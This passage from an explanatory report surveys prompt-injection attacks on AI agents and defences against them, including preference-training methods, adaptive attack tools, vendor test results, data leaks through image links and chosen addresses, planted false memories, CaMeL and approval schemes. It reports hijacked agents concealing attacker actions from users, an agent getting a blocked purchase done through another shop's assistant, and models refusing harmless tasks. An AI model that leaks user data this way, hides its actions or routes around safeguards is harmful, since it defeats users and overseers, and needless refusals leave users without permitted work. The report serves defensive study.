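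StruQ shows the model only the right answer, while *SecAlign* (2024) and its successor *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) use preference training, which also shows it a wrong answer to avoid. The *Meta-SecAlign* recipe needs no human labelling. A program takes a request and its data from a public collection, then picks a second request and plants it at the beginning or end of the data. The original model answers each request separately. Its answer to the user's request becomes the preferred response, and its answer to the planted request becomes the rejected one. In one example from Chen and colleagues' later version of the data, the user wants a program that finds prime numbers and the planted text asks for an anagram of "fire". The preferred response is the program, and the rejected one is "rife".

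Write $x_{\text{inj}}$ for the request together with the tampered data, $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the rejected one. The model in training gives a response the probability $\pi_\theta$, and a frozen copy of the original model gives it $\pi_0$. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x_{\text{inj}})}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x_{\text{inj}})} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x_{\text{inj}})}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x_{\text{inj}})}\right]$$

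where $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. This is direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method for training chat models. The margin $m$ grows as the model comes to favour the right answer more strongly than the original did. Dividing by $\pi_0$ stops the model from drifting far from the original and losing its other abilities, and $\beta$ controls how strongly.

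*Meta-SecAlign* works well against hand-written attacks. On Llama 3.1 8B, six hand-written templates succeeded on 98.1% of a set of text tasks before the training and 1.8% after it. But the genetic search still succeeded on 89.1% when it had 800 tries per task.

Chen and colleagues blame this partly on the comparison with the original model. The formula ties the new model to the original's behaviour on tampered text, which is the behaviour that needs to change. Their SecPO loss differs only in replacing $\pi_0(y \mid x_{\text{inj}})$ with $\pi_0(y \mid x_{\text{clean}})$, the original model's probability for the same response when the data contains no planted instruction. The training program already has the clean data because it planted the instruction itself.

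Each training example's pull on the model is proportional to $\sigma(-m)$. Suppose a planted instruction shifts the original model's log-odds by 40 towards the wrong answer, and $\beta$ is 0.1, the value Chen and colleagues use. At the start of training, $\sigma(-m)$ is 0.50 under DPO and 0.98 under SecPO. Once training has moved the log-odds back by 40, the model favours the wrong answer no more than the original did on clean data. At that point $\sigma(-m)$ is still 0.50 under SecPO but only 0.02 under DPO, so DPO training has almost stopped when it has only just undone the injection's effect.

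### Training on newly found attacks

Chen and colleagues also fault *Meta-SecAlign* for training on a few simple templates. They use adversarial training instead, which trains a model on attacks that work against its current version. In each round, one language model writes eight injections for a training example, the model being trained responds, and a second language model scores the responses. After 30 rounds, or 240 injections, they train the model on the best one. This took 18 hours on 16 high-end graphics cards for Llama 3.1 8B.

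The table shows the share of text tasks on which each attack succeeded at least once. Like RL-Hammer, PISmith is an attack model trained by reinforcement learning.

| Attack on Llama 3.1 8B | Original model (%) | Meta-SecAlign (%) | SecPO with adversarial training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six hand-written templates | 98.1 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Genetic search, 800 tries | 100 | 89.1 | 12.3 |
| TAP, 800 tries | 100 | 84.6 | 12.2 |
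| PISmith, 10 tries | 98.7 | 95.1 | 7.0 |

Every row except the first shows a difference of about seven to fourteen times between the two trained models, much as adaptive tests did for filters. The first row alone would suggest that they are about equally safe. Adversarial training with the old loss lowered the genetic search's success rate from 89.1% to 29.2%, and the new loss lowered it to 12.3%.

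The researchers then reused the saved attacks to train Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model, without searching for new ones. The training data contained no agents or tools, yet the protection carried over to agents that use tools. Given 800 tries on each of 80 AgentDojo cases, the genetic search succeeded on 81.3% with the original model, 78.8% with *Meta-SecAlign* and 8.8% with SecPO. The 8.8% represents only seven cases, so the true rate could easily be twice as high. The model's scores on ordinary tasks hardly changed. Each successful attack cost an average of $34.90 against SecPO, compared with $5.92 against *Meta-SecAlign*, though an attacker trying to get into someone's bank account would be willing to pay either amount.

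### Why more attacks can make a weaker model

He and colleagues tested whether the better attack tool produces better training data, using PISmith and RL-Hammer. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith hijacked the agent on 68.75% of 560 practice tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer hijacked it on 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers retrained the model on each collection, then tried three attacks it hadn't seen on 40 other tasks. They repeated this with Llama 3.1 8B and with a second training method, in which the model imitates recorded good behaviour. The table shows the success rate of the most effective of the three attacks in each case.

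| Model and training method | Trained on PISmith's attacks (%) | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 47.5 | 27.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 27.5 | 25.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 20.0 | 15.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 12.5 | 15.0 |

PISmith's larger collections produced the weaker model in three of the four setups, but only the first gap is large, at 19 hijacked tasks against 11. The other gaps are one or two tasks and could be chance. The 40 tasks were also unusually hard to defend. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* explains that the researchers chose them because simple attacks had already worked on them with the unprotected Qwen3-4B. The rates are therefore a poor guide to how often an ordinary task would go wrong.

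He and his colleagues suspect that the tools kept rewording a few tricks. A tool that is rewarded for each success can keep earning rewards with one trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, without finding a second. Both tools had checks meant to encourage variety, but these measured differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that their tool satisfied its check by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on thousands of such attacks may learn to resist only those few tricks.

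To test this, the researchers had a language model describe how each attack worked and reduced the descriptions to lists of basic techniques. They then measured how well each list explained ChatInject attacks, which neither tool had produced. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 out of 1 on Qwen3-4B, and PISmith's stopped improving early on. These results fit the explanation, but a language model did the scoring, and nobody has checked its scores against human judgment.

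PIPETTE, the paper's own system, gives its attack tool an extra reward when a successful attack uses a technique that isn't on the list yet. Training Qwen3-4B on PIPETTE's collection, with the same reinforcement learning as before, lowered the worst rate to 20.0%. This was also the largest collection, so having many successful attacks does no harm in itself, and the collection's size may explain part of the improvement.

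The full system also changes the defensive training. Before each action, the model has to check whether the latest tool result contains an instruction, and whether every planned tool call serves a goal the user authorised. The model also receives rewards for individual tokens, based on how likely each token would be if the model were told to ignore the injection and how likely if it were told to obey. This lets training correct the exact point where the agent went wrong, whereas a single score for the whole task can teach it to give up whenever something looks suspicious.

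Fixed attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against the two small models trained this way. With about 250 attempts per task, the genetic search succeeded on 2.5% of the 40 tasks with Llama 3.1 8B (compared with 17.5% without the training), 5% with Qwen3.6-27B (compared with 70%) and 10% with GPT-OSS-20B (compared with 92.5%). Qwen3-4B finished slightly more ordinary tasks than before the training (65% compared with 62%), but Qwen3.6-27B finished fewer of its users' tasks while under attack.

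A model with only 4 billion parameters wrote these attacks. Hofer and colleagues had found that using a weaker model to write attacks cut the success rate by three quarters, so an attacker with a stronger model would probably succeed more often. Chen and colleagues used the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro and more than three times as many attempts, so their 8.8% comes from a harder test.

### What the vendors report

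The large companies also train their models against injection, but publish less about how they do it. Their figures are hard to compare because the tests differ in the number of attempts, the attackers, and the safeguards around the model.

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser against an adaptive automated attacker that had 100 attempts per environment. VentureBeat reports figures for Opus 4.6 from its system card, the document a company publishes about a model's abilities and risks. The Decoder does the same for Opus 5, released in July 2026. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives results for OpenAI from an August update. The last two rows come from Chen and colleagues' own tests on AgentDojo.

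| Model and setting | Who attacked | What the rate counts | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, browser, model alone | Its maker | Each attempt | 8.0 |
| The same with improved safeguards | Its maker | Each attempt | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical computer use, no safeguards | Its maker | One attempt | 17.8 |
| The same | Its maker | At least one success in 200 | 78.6 |
| The same with safeguards | Its maker | At least one success in 200 | 57.1 |
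| Claude Opus 5, browser | Its maker | 129 scenarios | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5, general test | Gray Swan, a security firm | Within 15 attempts | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, instructions in outside content | Its maker | Each attempt | 3.77 |
| GPT-5.5, tool use | University researchers | At least one success in 800 | 11.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, tool use | University researchers | At least one success in 800 | 90.0 |

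The progress at Anthropic looks real. On Gray Swan's test, the rate of successful attacks fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Anthropic says Opus 5 improved more on resistance to injection than on any of its other agent tests. Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is impressive, although a true success rate of 2% would produce that result about one time in fourteen. Anthropic also has outside experts attack its models and pays people through a live bug bounty for attacks that work, so its results depend less on what its own staff thought to try.

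These are not the latest models. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September, and OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon in October, and Chen and colleagues cite the announcement as one of several posts reporting substantial progress. The 90% figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro may therefore be a poor guide to Google's current models. It still shows that a generally capable model isn't automatically resistant to injection, since Gemini 3.1 Pro finished more of the ordinary AgentDojo tasks than GPT-5.5 did.

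A model can also let through fewer attacks because it does less of what it is asked. Opus 5 let through 2.2% of attacks on DTaP, a collection of difficult agent tasks, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5.5. But on AgentDyn, where an agent has to change its plans according to what it reads, Opus 5 finished 70.0% of ordinary tasks, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5.5. Chen and colleagues looked into this and found that Opus 5 often refused harmless requests.

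### Many attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p$ at 1%, this gives a 63% chance of at least one success after 100 attempts and 87% after 200. Even a low success rate per email can therefore be a serious risk for an agent that reads an attacker's emails every day.

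If attempts were independent, the 17.8% success rate of a single attempt against Opus 4.6 without safeguards would rise to 79% after only eight attempts and to near certainty well before 200. In the test, it took 200 attempts to reach 78.6%. This is probably because some scenarios are easy to attack and others very hard, so an attacker who has failed fifty times is probably facing a hard one. Attempts may also resemble one another. However, an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than one who guesses independently each time.

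The setting can matter more than the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that the same Opus 4.6, without any safeguards, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment.

An attacker who publishes a prompt on the web gets an attempt each time an agent reads it. These attempts are far from independent, because a prompt that fails on one agent will often fail on the next one running the same model. The attacker's best plan is to test prompts privately on their own account and publish only those that worked. For a company choosing an agent, the attack success rate after many attempts is therefore more useful than the rate after one, because victims encounter prompts that have already worked in testing.

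### Does the training cover unreadable prompts?

Nearly all the attacks used in this training are readable text. *Meta-SecAlign* uses templates written by people, and language models wrote the injections for SecPO and PIPETTE. Chen and colleagues considered training on strings computed with gradients, but even the fastest methods take about a minute of computing per example. They tried a substitute that needs less computing, which directly adjusts the numbers representing the tokens and doesn't require them to match real text. It gave no more protection than the simple templates.

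Even so, some of the protection seems to carry over. They ran the gradient search of Zou and colleagues on their hardened Llama with full access to its weights, and the search succeeded 5.8% of the time, compared with 8.7% when the model was trained with the older DPO loss and the same adversarial training. Both rates are lower than those for the readable adaptive attacks, but the search may be the weaker attack. Hofer and colleagues found that it did about half as well as TAP on an undefended model.

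He and colleagues left out gradient attacks, arguing that methods designed for a single reply don't directly apply to an agent that alternates between writing and using tools. That is a weak reason, since Hofer and colleagues had already adapted one such method to these agents. Chen and colleagues leave gradient attacks outside their main threat model because a perplexity filter can catch the resulting strings. This is reasonable for an unreadable string on a web page, as long as the product has such a filter and the attacker hasn't tuned the string to pass it.

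Training may give broad protection, since a model that has learned to treat nothing in the data channel as an order should ignore planted instructions however they are written. SecPO training on text also stopped all attacks that wrote instructions on top of pictures, even with 1,600 attempts, whereas at least 77% had succeeded against *Meta-SecAlign*. But those pictures contained legible words, and neither study tested a prompt like those in *Imprompter*, where the task itself is unreadable. The models may therefore have learned only to recognise requests they can understand in the data channel.

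Chen and colleagues have released their hardened models for anyone to download. These are probably worse surrogates for attackers who want to compute planted prompts, because a search has fewer successes to build on. But an attacker can instead download the original model, which the researchers published alongside the hardened one for comparison. A prompt computed on the original may then fail against a product that runs the hardened version. If a company uses hardened weights that are public, the attacker can also search on exactly those weights, though the search will take more computation.

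For attackers computing prompts that users will run, a hardened model is probably about as useful a surrogate as the original. Hardening changes how the model responds to instructions in the data channel and is meant to leave everything else the same, including how it responds to prompts in the user's channel.

### A prompt in the user's own message

The main limit of the defence is that the model is trained to obey the user's message, which is where Alice pastes the prompt for her cover letter. Chen and colleagues assume that the agent knows which text to trust, and they exclude malicious requests in the user's message.

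OpenAI's best figure doesn't show that Alice is protected either. TechRepublic reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only about 0.05% of direct attacks generated by GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker. But OpenAI defines a direct attack as a user's attempt to override higher-ranking instructions, and Alice's prompt may not override any, since the developer allows the model to load images.

Chen and colleagues list a copied paragraph as an example of untrusted data, so a product could put pasted text in the data channel. This would work well when the user wants a summary or a translation, but Alice wants the assistant to follow the text she pastes. A model perfectly trained to ignore instructions in the data channel would ignore all her pasted prompts, including the honest ones, and she would soon look for a way to turn the feature off.

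Besides considering where an instruction came from, a model can also judge whether an action serves the user's evident purpose. Polishing a letter doesn't require sending its author's name and phone number to an unknown server, no matter who gave the instruction. PIPETTE's second check is similar. Checking actions doesn't have to make an agent too cautious to finish its tasks. In a test on Qwen3-4B, adding PIPETTE's two checks to the training raised the share of users' tasks the agent finished under the ChatInject attack from 45% to 57% and lowered the attack's success rate from 3.6% to 2.4%.

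PIPETTE takes the user's purpose from the user's message, but here the attacker wrote part of that message. The model would have to infer what Alice wants from the rest of the conversation and treat the unreadable part with suspicion. An attacker can also make the action look useful. Of the 140 attacks that still worked on Chen and colleagues' model in DTaP, 75 also let the agent finish the user's task. Many presented the attacker's action as a necessary step, such as creating a file that the agent's tests needed in order to pass.

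An obfuscated prompt can't easily contain such an excuse, because the user, and perhaps the model, couldn't read it. But the attacker computes the prompt to make the model start its response with the tool call, which leaves no room for a check beforehand. A model that always reasons before acting would be harder to attack this way, unless the attacker computes a prompt that steers the reasoning too. Researchers could test how well a model trained to check its actions resists such attacks by placing obfuscated prompts in the user's message and counting how often the model still sends the data.

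## What can a successful prompt do, and what limits the damage?

The damage depends on what the agent can reach. A chatbot without tools can only give a bad answer, but an agent with access to a person's email, files and payment details can do much of what that person could do at their own computer.

| Harm | What the agent needs |
|---|---|
| Leaking the conversation | Any way to contact an outside server, even just displaying an image |
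| Acting in the user's accounts | A logged-in browser, or a connection to a service such as email |
| Spending money | A payment tool, or a shop where the user is signed in |
| Changing what the agent does later | A memory that the agent can write to and that loads in later sessions |

Access to one account often gives access to others. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* reports on tests of five AI browsers and browser assistants that the security firm Zenity presented in August 2026. Some websites email a one-time code to confirm a login. Anthropic's Claude extension could get into accounts on these sites because it had access to the inbox and could wait for the code to arrive.

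Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* describes another of Zenity's tests, in which a user asked OpenAI's Atlas browser to sign up for a newsletter. Instructions hidden on the page made the agent open the user's WhatsApp and message every contact, without exploiting any flaw in WhatsApp itself. The message asked the contacts to sign up too, so the attack could spread.

### How displaying an image sends data out

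A model can include a picture in its reply by writing a link to it in Markdown, a simple format for web text. The chat window then requests the picture from the server named in the link. The request contains the picture's full address, so the server's owner can read any text in that address. If the address ends in "Leeds/teacher", the owner learns that someone in the conversation may be a teacher in Leeds.

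The prompt in *Imprompter* makes the model put the user's personal details into such an address. Alice doesn't have to click on anything for the attacker's server to record these details. The server returns a single transparent pixel, so she sees an empty reply. It also receives her IP address, which identifies her internet connection.

The data leaves only when the window loads the image, so a developer can stop the leak without changing the model. On September 9, 2024, Fu and colleagues told Mistral about the attack. Mistral rated it medium severity and, on September 13, stopped LeChat from displaying external images. The researchers confirmed that the fix worked. The model could still write the link, but nothing would request the address.

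This repair works whether the prompt is readable or obfuscated, and whether it comes from a user or a web page. Users lose only pictures from other sites. Willison thinks all chat interfaces should restrict images this way. ChatGLM's makers heard about the attack on September 18 and had just begun to address it when the paper came out.

Blocking images closes only one channel. Some of the prompts computed on GLM-4 made the model send keywords by opening a web page, so a product with a browser tool would still be exposed to them.

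### How often agents leak data

*Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025) tested a simulated banking agent in AgentDojo. The data that the agent read contained a planted instruction to email the user's details to an attacker. Across 16 banking tasks, the attack succeeded about 20% of the time on most of the six models and 40% on Llama 4. In a larger set of 48 tasks, the average success rate was about 15%.

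An attack counted as a success if the agent sent any sensitive data, so these figures don't mean the attacker got everything. Passwords leaked less often than other details. A request for the password alone never worked on five of the six models, while a request that left out the password worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet 93% of the time. When the request was for the password and one other detail, only GPT-3.5 and Llama 4 leaked the password, in 19% and 13% of cases. When it was for the password and two other details, most models leaked the password at least occasionally.

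The models seem to have learned that passwords are sensitive, which is different from noticing that a stranger is asking for data. A home address and an account balance could still be useful to a fraudster. All six models are now old. Alizadeh and colleagues also assume that users don't copy prompts from untrusted sources, so their results cover only prompts that agents run unknowingly.

### Whether the user finds out

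A user who learns of an attack quickly may be able to cancel a payment or change a password. *What Did You Do Behind My Back?!*, a study presented at the ICML conference in 2026, therefore separates attacks that the agent mentions in its final reply from those it leaves out. On Qwen3-235B, an attack designed to stay hidden succeeded and went unmentioned in up to 33.7% of cases, 3.3 percentage points more than the best earlier attack.

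Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, give fuller results for an attack of the same name. They ran it on 949 AgentDojo cases and used GPT-4o to judge whether the reply revealed the attacker's action. The table compares the attack with AgentDojo's standard attack, which poses as an urgent message from the user.

| Model | Standard attack succeeded (%) | Succeeded and concealed (%) | New attack succeeded (%) | Succeeded and concealed (%) |
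|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 37.6 | 29.7 | 55.4 | 36.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22.0 | 11.8 | 32.5 | 23.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.6 | 9.8 | 38.5 | 17.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.8 | 34.7 | 47.8 | 38.5 |

An agent can conceal a successful attack without intending to deceive the user, because its final reply tends to describe whatever it did last. In 71% of the successful attacks that agents reported, the agent had stopped right after the attacker's task. In 68% of those that agents concealed, it had returned to the user's task before replying. The new attack therefore tells the agent to resume the user's task after completing the attacker's.

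The new attack produced more concealed successes on every model. On Llama, the concealed share of successes rose from 54% to 73%. On the other three models that share fell, but the attack hijacked the agent often enough that the number of concealed successes still rose. Many ordinary attacks already go unreported without being designed to.

With some defences, most of the attacks that still succeed are hidden from the user. Task Shield, which checks whether each tool call serves the user's task, cut the new attack's success on Qwen from 55.4% to 11.2%, but the agent concealed nearly all of the remaining attacks (10.8% of all cases). Users therefore can't rely on the agent's own account of what it did. The software could instead list the actions from its log, which contains every tool call whatever the model's reply says. This would help on both routes, but only after the action, when any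 stolen data has already gone.

### Instructions that wait in memory

If a prompt gets a false note into an assistant's memory, the attack can outlast the conversation that it started in.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, tested this on personal agents that read email. The attacker sent one email and never saw how the agent reacted. An attack counted as successful if the agent saved a false note, did not reveal this in its reply, and behaved differently in a later session because of the note. The researchers generated the emails with a model they had trained against their own copy of such an agent.

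The whole sequence worked in 49 of 56 cases (87.5%) on the agent OpenClaw running GPT-5.4, and in 40 of 56 (71.4%) on an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code toolkit running Sonnet 4.6. The Hacker News' *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents* (2026) describes one case in which the note said that the user's daily limit on the payment service Zelle had risen to $10,000.

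These rates are for agents that run in the background, checking the inbox on a schedule and often sending the user no message. Attacks generally succeeded less often when the user could see a reply. The tests also began with the email already in the inbox, so in practice a spam filter might stop some attacks. The Hacker News reports that crude versions, which simply told the agent to save something quietly, mostly failed.

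The note can also come from a web page. In TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, Forcepoint warns that hidden text on a page can become a "fact" that an agent relies on weeks later in an unrelated task. According to IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, such attacks are still mainly research demonstrations, although the companies in Microsoft's study were already using memory prompts to advertise.

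Memory makes other defences harder to apply. A developer might take away an agent's tools for the rest of a session once it has read a stranger's email. But if the agent can still save a note, the attacker's instructions can carry over into the next session, when the agent has all its tools back and the note looks like something it learned about its user.

One expert IT Pro interviewed recommends recording the source and date of each memory and letting unverified memories expire. A memory based on an email should have no more authority than the email. Recording the source wouldn't help with a memory saved from a prompt the user pasted, because the record would name the user as the source. Showing the user every new memory before saving it would help in both cases, though it would be a nuisance for users if the agent saves many memories.

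### Limits on outgoing addresses

An agent that can open any web address can leak data much as an image link can. In 2024, OpenAI tried to prevent this by letting ChatGPT open only addresses that appeared in full in the user's prompt. *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection* (Schwartzman, 2024) showed two problems with this rule.

The first is that a choice between fixed addresses also carries information. An attacker can list one address for each age group and have the model open the one that fits the user. The server then learns the user's age group, although nobody added anything to the address. If the model makes $k$ such choices among $n$ addresses, it can send any of

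$$n^k$$

different messages. Seven choices among ten addresses are enough for any seven-digit number, and Schwartzman used a similar method to send a postal code. ChatGPT opened at most ten addresses per prompt, so the attack was limited to about ten characters. The rule therefore made stealing a whole conversation impractical, but a postal code or a short password could still get out.

The second problem arises when users paste in the attacker's text themselves. Schwartzman's victim pastes a large piece of code that contains the attacker's instructions and addresses. The rule allowed those addresses because they were in the user's message. Claude's page-fetching tool accepts only addresses that the user typed or a search returned, and this restriction could have the same weakness if it counts pasted text as typed.

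A limit on outgoing data protects Alice only if her message can't change it. A developer can set a fixed list of permitted sites, or block external addresses altogether, as Mistral did for images. The attacker's server isn't on the list, no matter who supplied the prompt. Schwartzman also suggests refusing to open links whenever a prompt contains pasted text. This is one of the few defences aimed specifically at attacks in which the user supplies the prompt, but it would annoy people who paste a link because they want the assistant to read it.

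Data can also leak through a permitted site. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if an agent may send email, an injected prompt can put sensitive data into a plausible-looking email. Data can leak the same way through any permitted service where the attacker can read what the agent posts, such as a shared document or a comment page. A list of permitted sites is therefore a strong defence for an assistant that mostly answers questions, but a weak one for an agent whose job is to write to people. Such an agent also needs limits on whom it can write to and what it can include.

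### Fewer privileges and the Rule of Two

Security engineers have long followed the principle of least privilege, which means giving each program only the access its task requires. An agent that summarises email needs to read the inbox, but not to send messages or change passwords.

Some systems have the model choose the tools for each task before it reads any outside data. Alizadeh and colleagues tested this defence, among others, on GPT-4o. It reduced the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed, and none of the defences fully prevented leaks on the larger set of tasks. It should also do little to protect Alice, because the attacker's prompt would be part of the request the model uses to choose its tools. Permissions fixed in advance, such as read-only access to a mailbox, would still apply.

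Meta's "Rule of Two", published in October 2025, turns least privilege into a simple test. It lists three properties that an agent may have in a session:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

Meta's "Rule of Two" lets an agent work alone if it has no more than two of three abilities: processing untrusted content, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or sending data out. If it needs all three, a person should supervise it, for example by approving its actions, or the developer should find another reliable check. An agent that reads strangers' emails and has access to the user's files would then be unable to send anything without approval. Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out is similar, but it covers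 only theft, while Meta's rule also covers actions such as deleting files.

The rule is easy to apply and doesn't depend on how well the model resists attacks. But an agent with only two of the properties can still do some harm. For example, an agent that reads untrusted pages and can post messages could spread a scam without seeing any private data. Many of the most useful agents need all three properties, so for them the rule mostly means asking for approval.

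When a user runs an attacker's prompt, the result of the test depends on what the developer counts as untrusted. Alice's assistant has access to her private conversation and can contact outside servers. If the developer trusts everything in her message, the assistant appears to have only those two properties and is allowed to act alone, even though the attacker's prompt gives it the third, untrusted input. Memory can cause a similar mistake, because a session that reads no outside text may still load a note that came from an attacker.

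### Asking the user

Approval is one of the few defences that could work well on both routes. Alice can't tell what her prompt does, but she would probably refuse if her assistant asked to send her name and phone number to an unfamiliar server.

Approval works only if the request shows the real action and appears before the action happens. The software should generate the request from the tool call, including the recipient and the data, because a hijacked model could describe the action misleadingly. In 2024, ChatGPT displayed a small notice after it had opened an address, which Schwartzman considered easy to overlook and too late.

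The usual objection is approval fatigue, in which a user who is asked about every click soon approves everything without reading. Vedomosti's *Четыре исследования выявили возможности для взлома ИИ-моделей* (2026) reports another concern, that extra checks would slow agents down when speed and autonomy are among their main attractions. Developers can reduce both problems by having agents ask only about actions that are hard to undo, such as payments, deletions and messages to new recipients. Even then, a user may approve an action that looks like a normal part of the task, as the $3 licence fee in Zscaler's case did.

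An approval rule also has to cover indirect ways of taking the restricted action. In another of Zenity's tests, Atlas put a tablet in the user's Amazon basket, and OpenAI's safeguards stopped it from completing the purchase. According to Gulf News, the researchers then had Atlas ask Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, to place the order, and Rufus did. Amazon was a permitted site, and the safeguard didn't cover actions by another company's agent. Amazon could have prevented this by requiring the customer to confirm the order, regardless of which agent requested it.

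### Planning without reading untrusted text

In 2023, Willison proposed splitting an agent between two models. One plans the actions without reading any untrusted text, and the other reads that text but has no tools. Google DeepMind's CaMeL, from 2025, builds on this idea and also tracks where every piece of data came from.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user wants to tell Bob that a meeting is at 3 pm, and Bob's email address is somewhere in a team's chat channel. Suppose an attacker has posted a message there that tells AI agents to forward the user's files and falsely says that Bob has a new address.

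1. The planning model receives the user's request and a description of the tools. It writes a short program that reads the channel, extracts Bob's address and sends him the note.
2. Software called the interpreter runs the first line. It stores the channel's messages, including the attacker's, and labels them as untrusted. The planning model never sees them.
3. The second line gives the messages to the reading model, which may return only an email address. Even if this model tries to obey the order to forward files, it has no tool for doing so, and the program contains no such step.
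4. The false claim about Bob can still work. The reading model may return the attacker's address, which the interpreter stores with a label showing that it came from untrusted messages.
5. Before sending the note, the interpreter checks the developer's policy for that tool. If the policy forbids untrusted recipients, the interpreter blocks the note. If there is no policy, the note goes to the attacker.

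The split stops the attacker from adding actions to the plan, and the labels are meant to keep the attacker from corrupting its data. The labels are harder to use well because Bob's real address would come from the same channel as a false one, so a strict policy would block the legitimate message too. The developer could have the software ask the user, or accept any address in the company's directory, but has to make such decisions for every sensitive tool.

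Nikolaou and colleagues add a check before the program runs. It examines every path through the plan. If a path breaks a policy, the check reports that path to the planning model, which can then try again. This avoids running a plan that would fail at the last step.

### Security and cost

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) evaluated CaMeL in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, published in October. They divided AgentDojo's tools among teams of agents, with one agent instructing the others. They set no policies, so the results measure the split alone. They tested each model on 949 attacks and 97 tasks without an attack.

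| Model | Attack succeeded, no CaMeL (%) | Attack succeeded, CaMeL (%) | Tasks finished, no CaMeL (%) | Tasks finished, CaMeL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 86.6 | 73.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 69.1 | 53.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 78.4 | 38.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 | 76.3 | 42.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.1 | 0.0 | 27.8 | 13.4 |

On average, CaMeL cut the attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. However, the older models finished far fewer tasks with it, and GPT-4.1 finished only about half as many as before. Most of the lost tasks failed because the model had to write the whole plan before seeing any data, so the plan could miss a step that a document turned out to require. Stronger models seem better at anticipating such steps. Fable 5's figures are low partly because it refused many harmless tasks. On the tasks it didn't refuse, its completion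 rate fell from 91.1% to 84.4%.

GPT-5.5 lost 13 percentage points with CaMeL and gained nothing in this test, because none of the attacks worked on it even without CaMeL. But these attacks were fixed, and Chen and colleagues' adaptive search had sometimes hijacked GPT-5.5. CaMeL should help strong models more against an attacker who adapts, since rewording a planted prompt doesn't help if the planning model never reads it.

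In each of the few attacks that still worked under CaMeL, one agent copied text from an untrusted source into its instructions for another agent, which treated them as a request from its user. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving the agents a separate channel for data. No attack then succeeded in any of the 949 cases on any model, but GPT-5.5 finished only 66.0% of its tasks. The researchers also acknowledge that CaMeL's interpreter can miss some of the ways untrusted data influences a value, so the guarantee depends on better software than the current version.

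Agents that operate a screen are harder to protect because they normally look at the screen before every step. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write programs with many branches to cover what might appear on the screen. The programs averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with 5 for AgentDojo tasks. The design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

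An attacker could still influence which branch of the plan the agent took, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. For example, a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement could make the agent click on a link to the attacker's site, because the plan already included dismissing cookie notices. Policies do little to prevent this, since a click at some point on the screen could have almost any effect. The researchers tried using a second model to check what the first one saw, but attackers could design images to get past that check too.

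### CaMeL and Alice

CaMeL assumes that the user's request is trustworthy. When Alice pastes the attacker's prompt, the planning model reads it and may write a program that does what the attacker wants. The attacker would have to compute the prompt for a model that writes programs instead of image links, but the split itself would not stop the attack.

CaMeL's labels could help, depending on the policy. A rule against untrusted recipients would probably let the data through, because the attacker's address arrived in Alice's own message. But the labels also record who may read each piece of data. A developer could mark Alice's conversation as readable only by her and require her approval before any of it goes elsewhere. That policy would protect her even though the plan is the attacker's, as long as it also covers images and links in the assistant's reply.

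A fixed limit on outgoing addresses gives much the same protection and is far simpler to build. It is probably the better choice for a chat assistant that rarely needs to contact other sites. CaMeL is more useful for agents that have to read untrusted text and send data to many places.

### What products use, and the attacks of July 2026

Most of the safeguards described in reports on AI browsers are permissions and approvals. *Open Sesame!*, a commentary from May 2026, lists site allowlists, permission prompts for individual actions and restricted modes. Anthropic added permission prompts for sensitive actions to its Chrome extension that month. Atlas had a check on purchases, and LeChat blocked external images. None of these reports describes a browser that separates planning from reading as CaMeL does.

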